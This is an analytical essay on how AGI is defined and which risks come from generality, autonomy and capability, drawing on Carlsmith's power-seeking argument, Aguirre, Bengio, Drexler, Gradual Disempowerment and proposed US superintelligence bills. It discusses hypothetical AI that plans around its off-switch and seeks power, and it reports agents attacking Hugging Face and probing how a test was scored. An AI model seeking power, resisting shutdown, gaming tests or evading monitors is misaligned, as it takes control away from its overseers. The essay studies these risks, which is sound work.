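The first bias supports Häggström's claim that a system would protect its goal. None of the biases amounts to a drive for survival or power. Gallow shows this with a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her another choice if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. He calls the thesis of instrumental convergence "mostly false" and concludes that it does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

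His result is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know what a superintelligence would do without knowing anything about its goals. It is much less reassuring about the systems companies would build. Most random desires concern arbitrary combinations of events, and electricity is no more useful for these than anything else. But the factory system's goal is to make chairs, and electricity helps with that. His two-option result also has little bearing on resources, since people gather resources mainly to improve their position for later choices.

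If the factory's owners ask for 500 chairs by Friday, taking over the power grid would still be a slow and risky way to deliver them. Even a system that maximises output without limit may do better by buying electricity than by stealing it, at least while people are strong enough to punish theft. The argument therefore depends on whether the goal has an upper limit and on how strongly people can resist.

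Others have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. He disputes the general proofs, and a particular system could seek power even if no theorem covers it.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids much of this dispute by not relying on a definition of general intelligence. He uses "intelligence" as a loose label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that very little rests on the term. His argument concerns any system with three properties:

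- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably accurately what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

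The factory scheduling program has at most the first property. The system that plans around the off-switch has the other two, and it has all three if it also outperforms the best human engineers or negotiators. It could have all three without being able to write a poem or diagnose a rash.

Carlsmith compares the danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. A system with these three properties might do both if its objectives were wrong.

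His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building systems with all three properties is possible and affordable | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 20.8% |
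| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause enormous harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

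This form of the argument does not equivocate, because every premise uses the same three properties. The earlier objections become reasons to change particular probabilities. Someone who agrees with Müller and Cannon that capable systems would reconsider bad goals can lower the third or fourth probability. So can someone persuaded by Gallow, since Carlsmith also expects power to be useful for many objectives. The argument does not require Carlsmith to show that catastrophe is the default outcome, or these critics to show that it is impossible.

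### What 7.9% means

Suppose someone thinks that the systems of 2026 already satisfy the first premise. Replacing 0.65 with 1 gives:

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079, or about 7.9%

The original risk estimate was about 5%. It would have been about 7.9% without the doubt about whether anyone could affordably build such systems by 2070, but that higher number is not an estimate of the risk today.

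The other five probabilities date from 2021, when Carlsmith had to average over many ways the first premise might come true. Seeing how it came true would change them. The third probability should fall if the systems turned out to be easy to correct, and rise if they kept getting around their restrictions. If the first premise came true early, there would also be more years before 2070 for the later steps to happen.

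Carlsmith's revised estimate also supports this. It is above 10%, but certainty about the first premise would bring the total only to 7.9%. If he kept the same structure, he must have raised the probability of at least one other premise.

Whether the first premise is true yet is also debatable. Astra can potentially break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made plans and carried them out. But METR found that those agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, which is weak evidence that they accurately understood what power over people would bring them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also far from outperforming the best human researchers.

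### Which property does the work?

In the classical argument, "superintelligence" covers both a system's ability to win a conflict and its reason to start one. The system could win because of its high performance, and it would have a reason to start one because it has a fixed final goal and can plan for it. The argument requires only enough generality for the system to take account of owners, off-switches and power supplies as well as the objects of its task, such as chairs.

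Müller and Cannon give generality a much larger role because they think it also brings the ability to question goals, which makes the system safer. Their version makes the classical argument look weaker than it is, because it takes being "out of human control" as a premise, whereas Bostrom tries to derive it from instrumental convergence. Häggström restores that step, and his version depends mostly on the goal being stable. His reasoning would not apply to an equally capable system with changeable or competing goals.

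In Carlsmith's version, agentic planning and strategic awareness give a system a reason to seek power, and its advanced capability determines how far it succeeds. He treats problems with the system's objectives separately, in the third and fourth premises. He places less weight on recursive self-improvement than earlier writers did, and the first premise does not mention it.

The argument therefore requires less breadth than most definitions of AGI do. It still applies to a system that fails at half the tasks an ordinary adult can do, if that system plans, understands why power is useful and excels at something like engineering or persuasion. A company therefore cannot rebut Carlsmith by pointing to those failures. Removing the system's ability to plan would be a better answer, and some researchers propose to build AI that way.

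## Which risks remain if an AI is general but not autonomous, or autonomous but not general?

An AI that could not plan would still pose some of the risks that come with its other properties. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes deliberately leaving out one property. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, so it corresponds to performance level. "Full" AGI has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people, a much higher standard than matching the median skilled adult.

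Aguirre thinks risk depends on how many of three properties a system combines: autonomy, generality and high capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he puts systems with only one of them in the least worrying group. His examples are a program that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous. A driverless car is autonomous and capable but not general, because it can only drive. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems with all three until people know how to do it safely. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and admits that they are not automatically safe, though their dangers differ in kind from those of systems with all three.

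His reason is that this combination makes people so effective, so an AI that had it would let companies replace them outright. A narrow system still needs a person to handle whatever falls outside its field, and a system without autonomy still needs a person to direct it.

### General but not autonomous

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI could become general without any general agent. He starts from how companies already develop AI, as a set of services. A service receives a task, works on it with limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops.

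Suppose a drug company uses one service to search the literature, a second to propose molecules, a third to predict side effects and a fourth to design trials. None has the goal of making a drug succeed, and none can do another's job. Drexler's collection would also include services that develop new services, so the company could have one built for a task that no existing service can do. The collection could therefore take on almost any task, and could eventually perform far above the human level. It could also speed up AI research without any single program rewriting itself.

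Drexler claimed that people could get most of the benefits without giving one system broad abilities and long-term goals, though he did not claim that agents were impossible. Aguirre would similarly allow composite systems that are both general and highly capable, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be a single system with broad knowledge, but it would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by weighing what each theory implies.

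Suppose the question is whether a new drug will damage the liver. The system gives theory A a 70% chance of being right and theory B a 30% chance. If A is right, the risk of damage is 10%, and if B is right, it is 80%. The answer is then:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31, or 31%

The Scientist AI does not choose answers to please the user or bring about a particular result. It treats what people write as evidence to be explained, so it does not have to conclude that a drug is harmless just because many websites say so. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system for research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high.

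The 2025 paper was a research plan, not a description of a finished system. Anthropic's auto mode already checks agents in a similar way, and it missed some dangerous commands in the company's experiment. A system that reports its uncertainty honestly might do better, but researchers still have to show this for actions nobody has seen before.

### Why the autonomy comes back

A system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result back to the system and repeat. Similarly, if a program rather than a person chooses which of Drexler's services to use next, the program and the services together start to look like an agent.

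Companies have a strong commercial reason to turn AI tools into agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people slow tools down. Suppose a service proposes a step in one minute and a person takes nine minutes to review it. Together they complete six steps an hour, while the service alone could complete sixty. A company that keeps the review has to believe that the mistakes it catches are worth a tenfold loss of speed, and its competitors may not agree. Branwen also argued that agents can learn more because they can choose which information to collect.

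Events since then mostly support him. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other abilities but that the major companies were putting vast resources into it. By August 2026, a program was approving individual steps instead of a person by default in many Claude Code sessions. This does not prove that every tool will become an agent. Airlines, for example, still employ two pilots on planes with autopilot because the law requires it and crashes are expensive. But this shift toward autonomy does mean that a safe design is not enough, so Aguirre relies on governments to enforce the limit.

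### Misuse without autonomy

People could still use a general AI without autonomy to do harm. Keep the Future Human gives the example of someone who wants a team of chemists to design a weapon. Today that person needs money and has to find the chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. Any of them might refuse or call the police. An obedient AI offers the expertise without that obstacle.

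Misuse of this kind does not require generality either. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at a small company altered a program that designs medicines. The program normally penalised toxic molecules, and the researchers had it reward them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon takes far more than a list of candidates. The program was narrow and ran only when instructed, so it would have counted as a tool under most definitions.

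Generality makes misuse worse because a system can help with both the design and the steps around it, and autonomy makes it worse because a system can carry out some of those steps itself. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough while a responsible company controls access. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can usually remove the safeguards, so he wants strict limits on which models anyone may release this way.

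His chapter lists other risks that would survive a ban on AGI:

- AI can impersonate people, which makes fraud easier and damages public debate.
- It can replace much human work, although fewer entire jobs would disappear than with AGI.
- Companies can use it to hold people's attention and manipulate them, with content made for one particular person.

An AI that persuades people one conversation at a time doesn't need autonomy, because the people it persuades take the actions. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear…maybe", which seems about right. The lack of autonomy does prevent a system from starting a conflict with people without being told to, as long as nobody restores the autonomy.

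### Autonomous but not general

Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, quoted earlier) and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risk to them. They rank systems by how much the model controls the flow of a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between options, then decides which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set in advance. They want developers to stop short of that level.

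They were writing about agents built on language models, which are fairly general. Narrow programs are a useful test of their claim because such programs show what autonomy does with almost no generality.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, switched on new software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and an old, unused function began to run there. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the faulty system made over four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and soon had to sell itself to a competitor. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made things worse.

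The software could only trade, and it traded badly. It was dangerous because it could spend the firm's money faster than people could work out what was wrong. A fixed spending limit would have stopped it without reducing its autonomy in other respects.

Self-spreading programs are harder to stop because they also leave their owners' machines. In May 2017 WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it and found, almost by accident, that copies which got a reply from it stopped attacking.

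WannaCry could not detect what Hutchins had done or remove the check. A person would have had to write a new version. The main protection that narrowness gives is that the program keeps doing the same thing, so one good countermeasure can work everywhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, by contrast, looked for another route when they met an obstacle.

These cases support Mitchell and colleagues if we compare two versions of the same system, one with more freedom than the other. They do not show that more autonomous systems are always more dangerous. For example, a thermostat runs for years without human approval but poses little danger.

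One problem with counting properties, as Aguirre does, is that the worst outcome depends as much on what a system is connected to as on how many of the three properties it has. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. People found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. If the computers had been able to launch missiles by themselves, a narrow program that did its one task poorly could have started a nuclear war.

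### Generality as the hazard

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that the problems start with generality. Most of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces the pursuit of AGI to a group of utopian movements and links those movements to eugenics. The article's argument about engineering does not depend on this history, which concerns people's motives.

Engineers normally specify what a product is for and the conditions it has to work under, then test it under those conditions. A bridge, for example, has to carry a certain load in a certain wind. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone in any setting, because there is no list of conditions to test. They conclude that such a system is inherently unsafe, and recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

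If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time (3 ÷ 1,000). But this holds only if the tests have the same mix of tasks that users will bring. A tester can come close to that mix for a program that reads X-rays, but chatbot users may ask next month for things that nobody has thought of yet. Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI has the same problem.

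Defenders of general systems can reply that people already rely on products that have no single purpose, such as computer processors, which run programs their designers never imagined. People also rely on doctors, though a medical degree does not prove that a doctor will handle every patient well. A hospital can test a general model on the task it plans to use it for, and developers can test for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into protected systems. Some properties might be provable whatever the task. Keep the Future Human suggests formally proving that a person can always switch a system off, though formal proof currently works only for short programs and simple properties.

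The reply shows that a particular use can be made safe, but not that the model itself is safe. The processor's designers can specify how it must carry out each instruction, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for a language model. A different user can also learn very little from the hospital's test. So Gebru and Torres overstate the problem if they mean that people cannot use a general system safely for anything, but they have a strong case against declaring one safe in general.

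*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues including Margaret Mitchell, objects to AGI as a goal and describes six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins because of money or circumstance rather than merit. A third is "generality debt", in which developers who promise a general system can put off deciding what it is for and who should benefit. The other three are poor science, the pretence that the goal is free of values, and the exclusion of people from outside the field. The paper calls on researchers to pursue more specific and more varied goals.

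*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) adds a financial motive, arguing that a vague technology attracts investors because each can imagine a different use for it. Vagueness also helps the technology survive disappointment, since its promoters can change what they promise. Insulin lacks this flexibility because it is judged on whether it treats diabetes. The paper's evidence is statements by prominent supporters of AGI, which show how they promote it but not how much money the vagueness brings in. Hype can also coexist with danger, since investors who believe exaggerated promises may pay for systems that turn out to be powerful.

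Dropping AGI as a goal might not make anyone safer, because a company could stop using the word and build the same model as an "agent platform". The term also has a use that its critics do not rule out. Aguirre uses it to name the combination he wants governments to prohibit. His position is compatible with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main demand, because he too thinks researchers should stop aiming at AGI.

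### Harm without a single powerful agent

Drexler's collection of services would make it harder for one system to seize power, but it might not stop people from gradually losing influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function.

A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work, and they can put pressure on it by striking or refusing to cooperate. If AI does nearly all the work and a few companies pay nearly all the tax, the government loses much of its reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers often depend less on their citizens. People would still have the vote, but companies that no longer needed workers or customers in the usual sense could spend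 heavily on politics, and AI-written news and entertainment could shape what voters want. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to prevent, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

This scenario can happen even if every AI system follows instructions and managers choose each one because it is cheaper than a person. AI has to replace people in most kinds of work, which requires a lot of generality overall, but thousands of narrow programs can provide that generality together.

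One reply is that people will still own things and make laws. *Keep the Future Human* proposes public stakes in AI companies that would pay dividends to everyone, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These could help a great deal, but people would have to secure them while governments still needed their support. Another reply is that most people in rich countries once worked on farms, and they kept their political power when machines took over that work. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the former farm workers moved into other jobs that the economy needed. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when few such jobs are left.

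The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would question how fast any of this could happen. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its surroundings). People decide how much power to grant, and can limit it with permissions, monitoring and automatic shutoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that useful technologies spread slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

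*AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) argues that nothing in particular happens on the day a system becomes an AGI. The effects come later, as people adopt it, and differ between industries. A government that waited for AGI before acting, or relied entirely on preventing it, would be focusing on the wrong thing. The false missile alarm fits this view well, because whether the computers could launch anything mattered far more than how intelligent they were.

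Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when a system can use its capability to gain power without permission, for example by breaking into well-protected computers. They could answer that the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI's controls failed. That is true, but it also means that controls have to improve as capability does. Slow adoption offers little protection here, because a laboratory can run thousands of agents before any outside company has bought one.

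Kulveit and colleagues argue that if firms that hand over more decisions to AI do better than those that don't, each firm's choice is voluntary but the outcome may be one nobody would have chosen. Both pairs of arguments are about the power people give to AI, but they differ on whether people can be expected to withhold that power when doing so costs money.

### Which risk needs which property?

The table shows how seven risks depend on the six properties introduced at the beginning. "Needed" means the risk hardly arises without the property, and "worse" means the property increases the risk. The entries are judgements, and several are open to argument.

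| Risk | Generality | Performance level | Autonomy | Continual learning | Self-improvement | Absence of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as weapon design | Worse | Needed, in one field | Worse | Not needed | Not needed | Worse |
| Runaway accident, as at Knight Capital | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, if only for minutes |
| Failure in a situation nobody tested | Worse | Not needed | Worse | Worse, since behaviour can change after testing | Worse, for the same reason | Worse |
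| Loss of control to a system that seeks power | Needed, enough to understand people and off-switches | Needed, in fields that bring power | Needed | Worse | Worse | Partly a cause, partly the result |
| Mass unemployment | Needed, across all systems together | Needed | Worse | Worse | Worse | Not needed |
| Concentration of power in a few owners | Worse | Needed | Worse | Worse | Worse | Not needed |
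| Gradual loss of human influence | Needed, across all systems together | Needed | Worse | Worse | Worse | Often the result |

The row on loss of control follows Carlsmith's three properties, with agentic planning and strategic awareness divided between generality and autonomy. None of the seven risks strictly requires self-improvement, though it could bring most of them sooner and leave less time to respond. The last column also shows that overseeing an AI does not always protect other people. Owners who used AI to take over a country might oversee the AI perfectly, and that oversight would leave everyone else worse off.

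Aguirre's claim holds in the sense that a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable carries every risk in the table. But removing one property reduces some risks more than others. Misuse and concentration of power remain largely unchanged without autonomy. If a system is autonomous but not very general, the main danger is an accident, and its severity depends on what the system can access.

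### How much of the disagreement is about words?

If people mean different things by AGI, they may be arguing about different systems. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how often this happens. They analysed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures, up to April 2025. Language models did most of the work:

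1. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the arguments into premises. A third compared and merged the results.
2. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement. They also filled in unstated premises that an argument needed.
3. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one. There were 26 of the first and 43 of the second, which made 1,118 pairs, and 1,072 of them contained a real disagreement.
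4. For each of these pairs, the models looked for the "root", the earliest conflict that did not depend on another one.

In one pair, Yann LeCun said that designers can control how AI behaves, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, said that controlling AGI or superintelligence is impossible. The models identified this difference as the root of the two men's disagreement and labelled it factual.

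The table gives the results of the December 2025 study and of a larger version of the analysis covering 7,477 pairs. "Expected" is the share each type would have if the roots matched the mix of premises.

| Type of root disagreement | 2025 study | Expected | Larger version | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9% | 28.0% | 40.2% | 28.7% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 38.1% | 19.0% | 38.6% |
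| Definitional | 17.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Moral ("evaluative" in the larger version) | 1.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(The published shares for 2025 add up to slightly more than 100%.)

In the first study, definitions were the root of about one disagreement in six, nearly five times the expected share. In the larger version, they were the root of one in twenty-five, and the difference from the expected share was too small to distinguish from chance. The share rooted in causal claims was nearly the same in both, so causal claims were the root about twice as often as definitions in the first study and ten times as often in the larger version.

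The pairing helps explain why the figure for definitions was so unstable. Each optimistic conclusion appeared in up to 43 pairs, so the 17.3% (about 185 pairs) could come from as few as five optimistic conclusions that used a term unusually. The larger version accounts for this by treating the conclusions, rather than the pairs, as independent evidence.

Both versions may also miss some disputes about words. In the 2025 study, half of the definitional premises were unstated, so the models had to infer them. LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute may be partly about words, since whether people can control "AGI" depends partly on how much autonomy the term implies. About 88% of the guests were men, and most of those who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, so the sample is not representative either.

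Still, many of the causal disputes are about the properties themselves. In the larger version, eight guests argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from human misuse. Three argued that a system can be highly intelligent without being autonomous, so people can keep control. But ten guests described AI that improves itself until it escapes control. A shared definition of AGI would not settle whether high capability tends to bring autonomy, or whether people will keep the two apart when doing so is expensive.

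Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts differ about facts, theories or values, instead of pressing them to agree. Truong and colleagues think some of these disputes can be tested, such as those about the effect of a regulation, but that evidence can do little to settle whether the risk comes from misuse or from advanced AI itself. That may be too pessimistic, because investigators can get evidence on that question by finding out what a group of agents was trying to do and who had told them to do it.

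## How do laws, contracts and company policies define these systems?

In a law or a contract, a definition can determine who pays a fine, who goes to prison or who may use a technology. A definition that requires a system to meet every condition on a list covers far fewer systems than one that requires it to meet any one of them.

### "All" and "or" in two American bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

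1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

This definition comes closer to describing an AI that acts and improves itself without supervision than any of the five influential definitions do. A frontier model of late 2026 would probably not qualify. Agents can run through the night, but working "effectively" towards broad objectives is harder. The AI that ran a shop, for example, fell behind on the rent. It is undecided whether Astra matches people in most cognitive tasks. The third condition is the easiest to meet because of the words "potentially" and "plausibly". An agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions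 might satisfy it.

Requiring all three conditions rather than any one makes a big difference. If an assessor gave each condition an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If any one were enough, the chance would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 94%.

Few duties in this bill, though, depend on whether a system meets the definition of superintelligence. The main obligations apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, data or model weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters mainly for the programme's advice to Congress, which would include options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

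The same bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, as any one of seven kinds of behaviour. One of them is operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended. The July attack on Hugging Face would count, but so would a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has told it to use English. An engineer could quickly correct the chatbot, so this definition is much weaker than one that requires people to be unable to correct or stop a system. It suits a programme that collects data on incidents better than it would suit a ban.

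A February 2026 copy of AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a much wider bill that includes an Energy Department programme of the same name, as well as rules on chatbots and children.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose "or" instead of "all". Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. As Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes, Sanders announced it on the day OpenAI released Astra. The description of what the bill would ban changed during September:

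| Document, September 2026 | Comparison with people | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 3 September | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" | Systems that could overthrow governments, or that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Early summary | Systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
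| Release, 23 September | An AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains" | An AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The first row comes from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The second comes from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the third. The bill itself seems to follow the later wording. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

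The change matters because, under the early summary, a system that only equalled the median skilled adult in a broad range of tasks could be a forbidden superintelligence. Astra would almost certainly fit that wording. Because the new federal department's tasks include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", a literal reading would have required OpenAI to destroy a product it had just released.

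"Exceeds" and "most domains" make the later wording stricter, but still far less strict than Bostrom's standard, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Whether Astra meets the later wording depends on which people it has to exceed. It may exceed the median adult in most written tasks, but nobody has shown that it exceeds the best experts in most fields. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable. A vague boundary is a serious problem because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

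The first half of the bill's definition also covers systems that are not autonomous, because it compares AI with human performance without mentioning autonomy. Yet autonomy is what the bill's sponsor fears most. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders warns of a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would only explain the world and answer questions, but it would be illegal if it did so better than people in most domains.

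A reasonable defence of this is that a short program can turn a system that answers questions into an agent, so a ban on agents alone would be easy to evade. Hawley and Blumenthal address the same problem by keeping autonomy in their definition but including systems that "can easily be modified" to have it.

The second half of the Sanders–Casar definition is closer to Carlsmith's argument, since a system could meet it without matching people in most domains. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer this ability from narrower tests of hacking, deception or weapon design.

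### Does an AI that builds another AI modify itself?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes self-modification one of three requirements for superintelligence, while the Sanders–Casar bill treats it as a warning sign. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists it among the "superintelligence precursor characteristics", together with deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as something for the department to watch for. The difference matters to companies whose agents rewrite their own tools, as some experimental agents already do.

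Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But an AI can develop other models without changing its own functions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it helped to train Luna. A rule about a system's "own functions" could therefore exclude most of the AI research that laboratories now automate, yet apply to an agent that only edits its software to display files more conveniently.

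Another proposal describes a process instead of a system. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that under the new version, developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and undergo audits of it. The term here covers AI that contributes to the next models while people do little of the work. The requirements would cover Sol's work on Luna if people had done little of it. What counts as "little" is still undefined, and Anthropic's experience with rating its own research suggests that defining it would not be easy.

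None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

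The election makes Congress more likely to hold a hearing than to pass a law. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Even people who share the sponsors' worry are divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach.

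### Counting operations

Legislators who want a clearer boundary often set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until the new department has staff and rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold is 10^26 operations.

A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need:

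6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The pause would apply to this model, although the model would reach only about an eighth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, so it is almost certainly above the pause's threshold and very probably above the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold.

With such a threshold, a company can work out its position before training begins, and philosophers and psychologists don't have to agree with the result. But computing power is only a rough sign of what a model can do. The computation needed to reach GPT-2's level has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. If the computation needed for frontier abilities fell at that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in about two and a half years by one that needs only 10^25, which would fall below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold.

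A count of training operations also leaves out everything that happens after training. For example, a different harness sharply raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training. Legislators can update the threshold, but they may not be able to do so quickly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition takes effect only if Congress passes another law approving it.

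### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may" adapt after deployment. Autonomy here means only some degree of independence from human involvement, and "may" makes adaptation optional, so a language model with fixed weights still qualifies. The definition separates AI from ordinary software and was not intended to identify dangerous agents.

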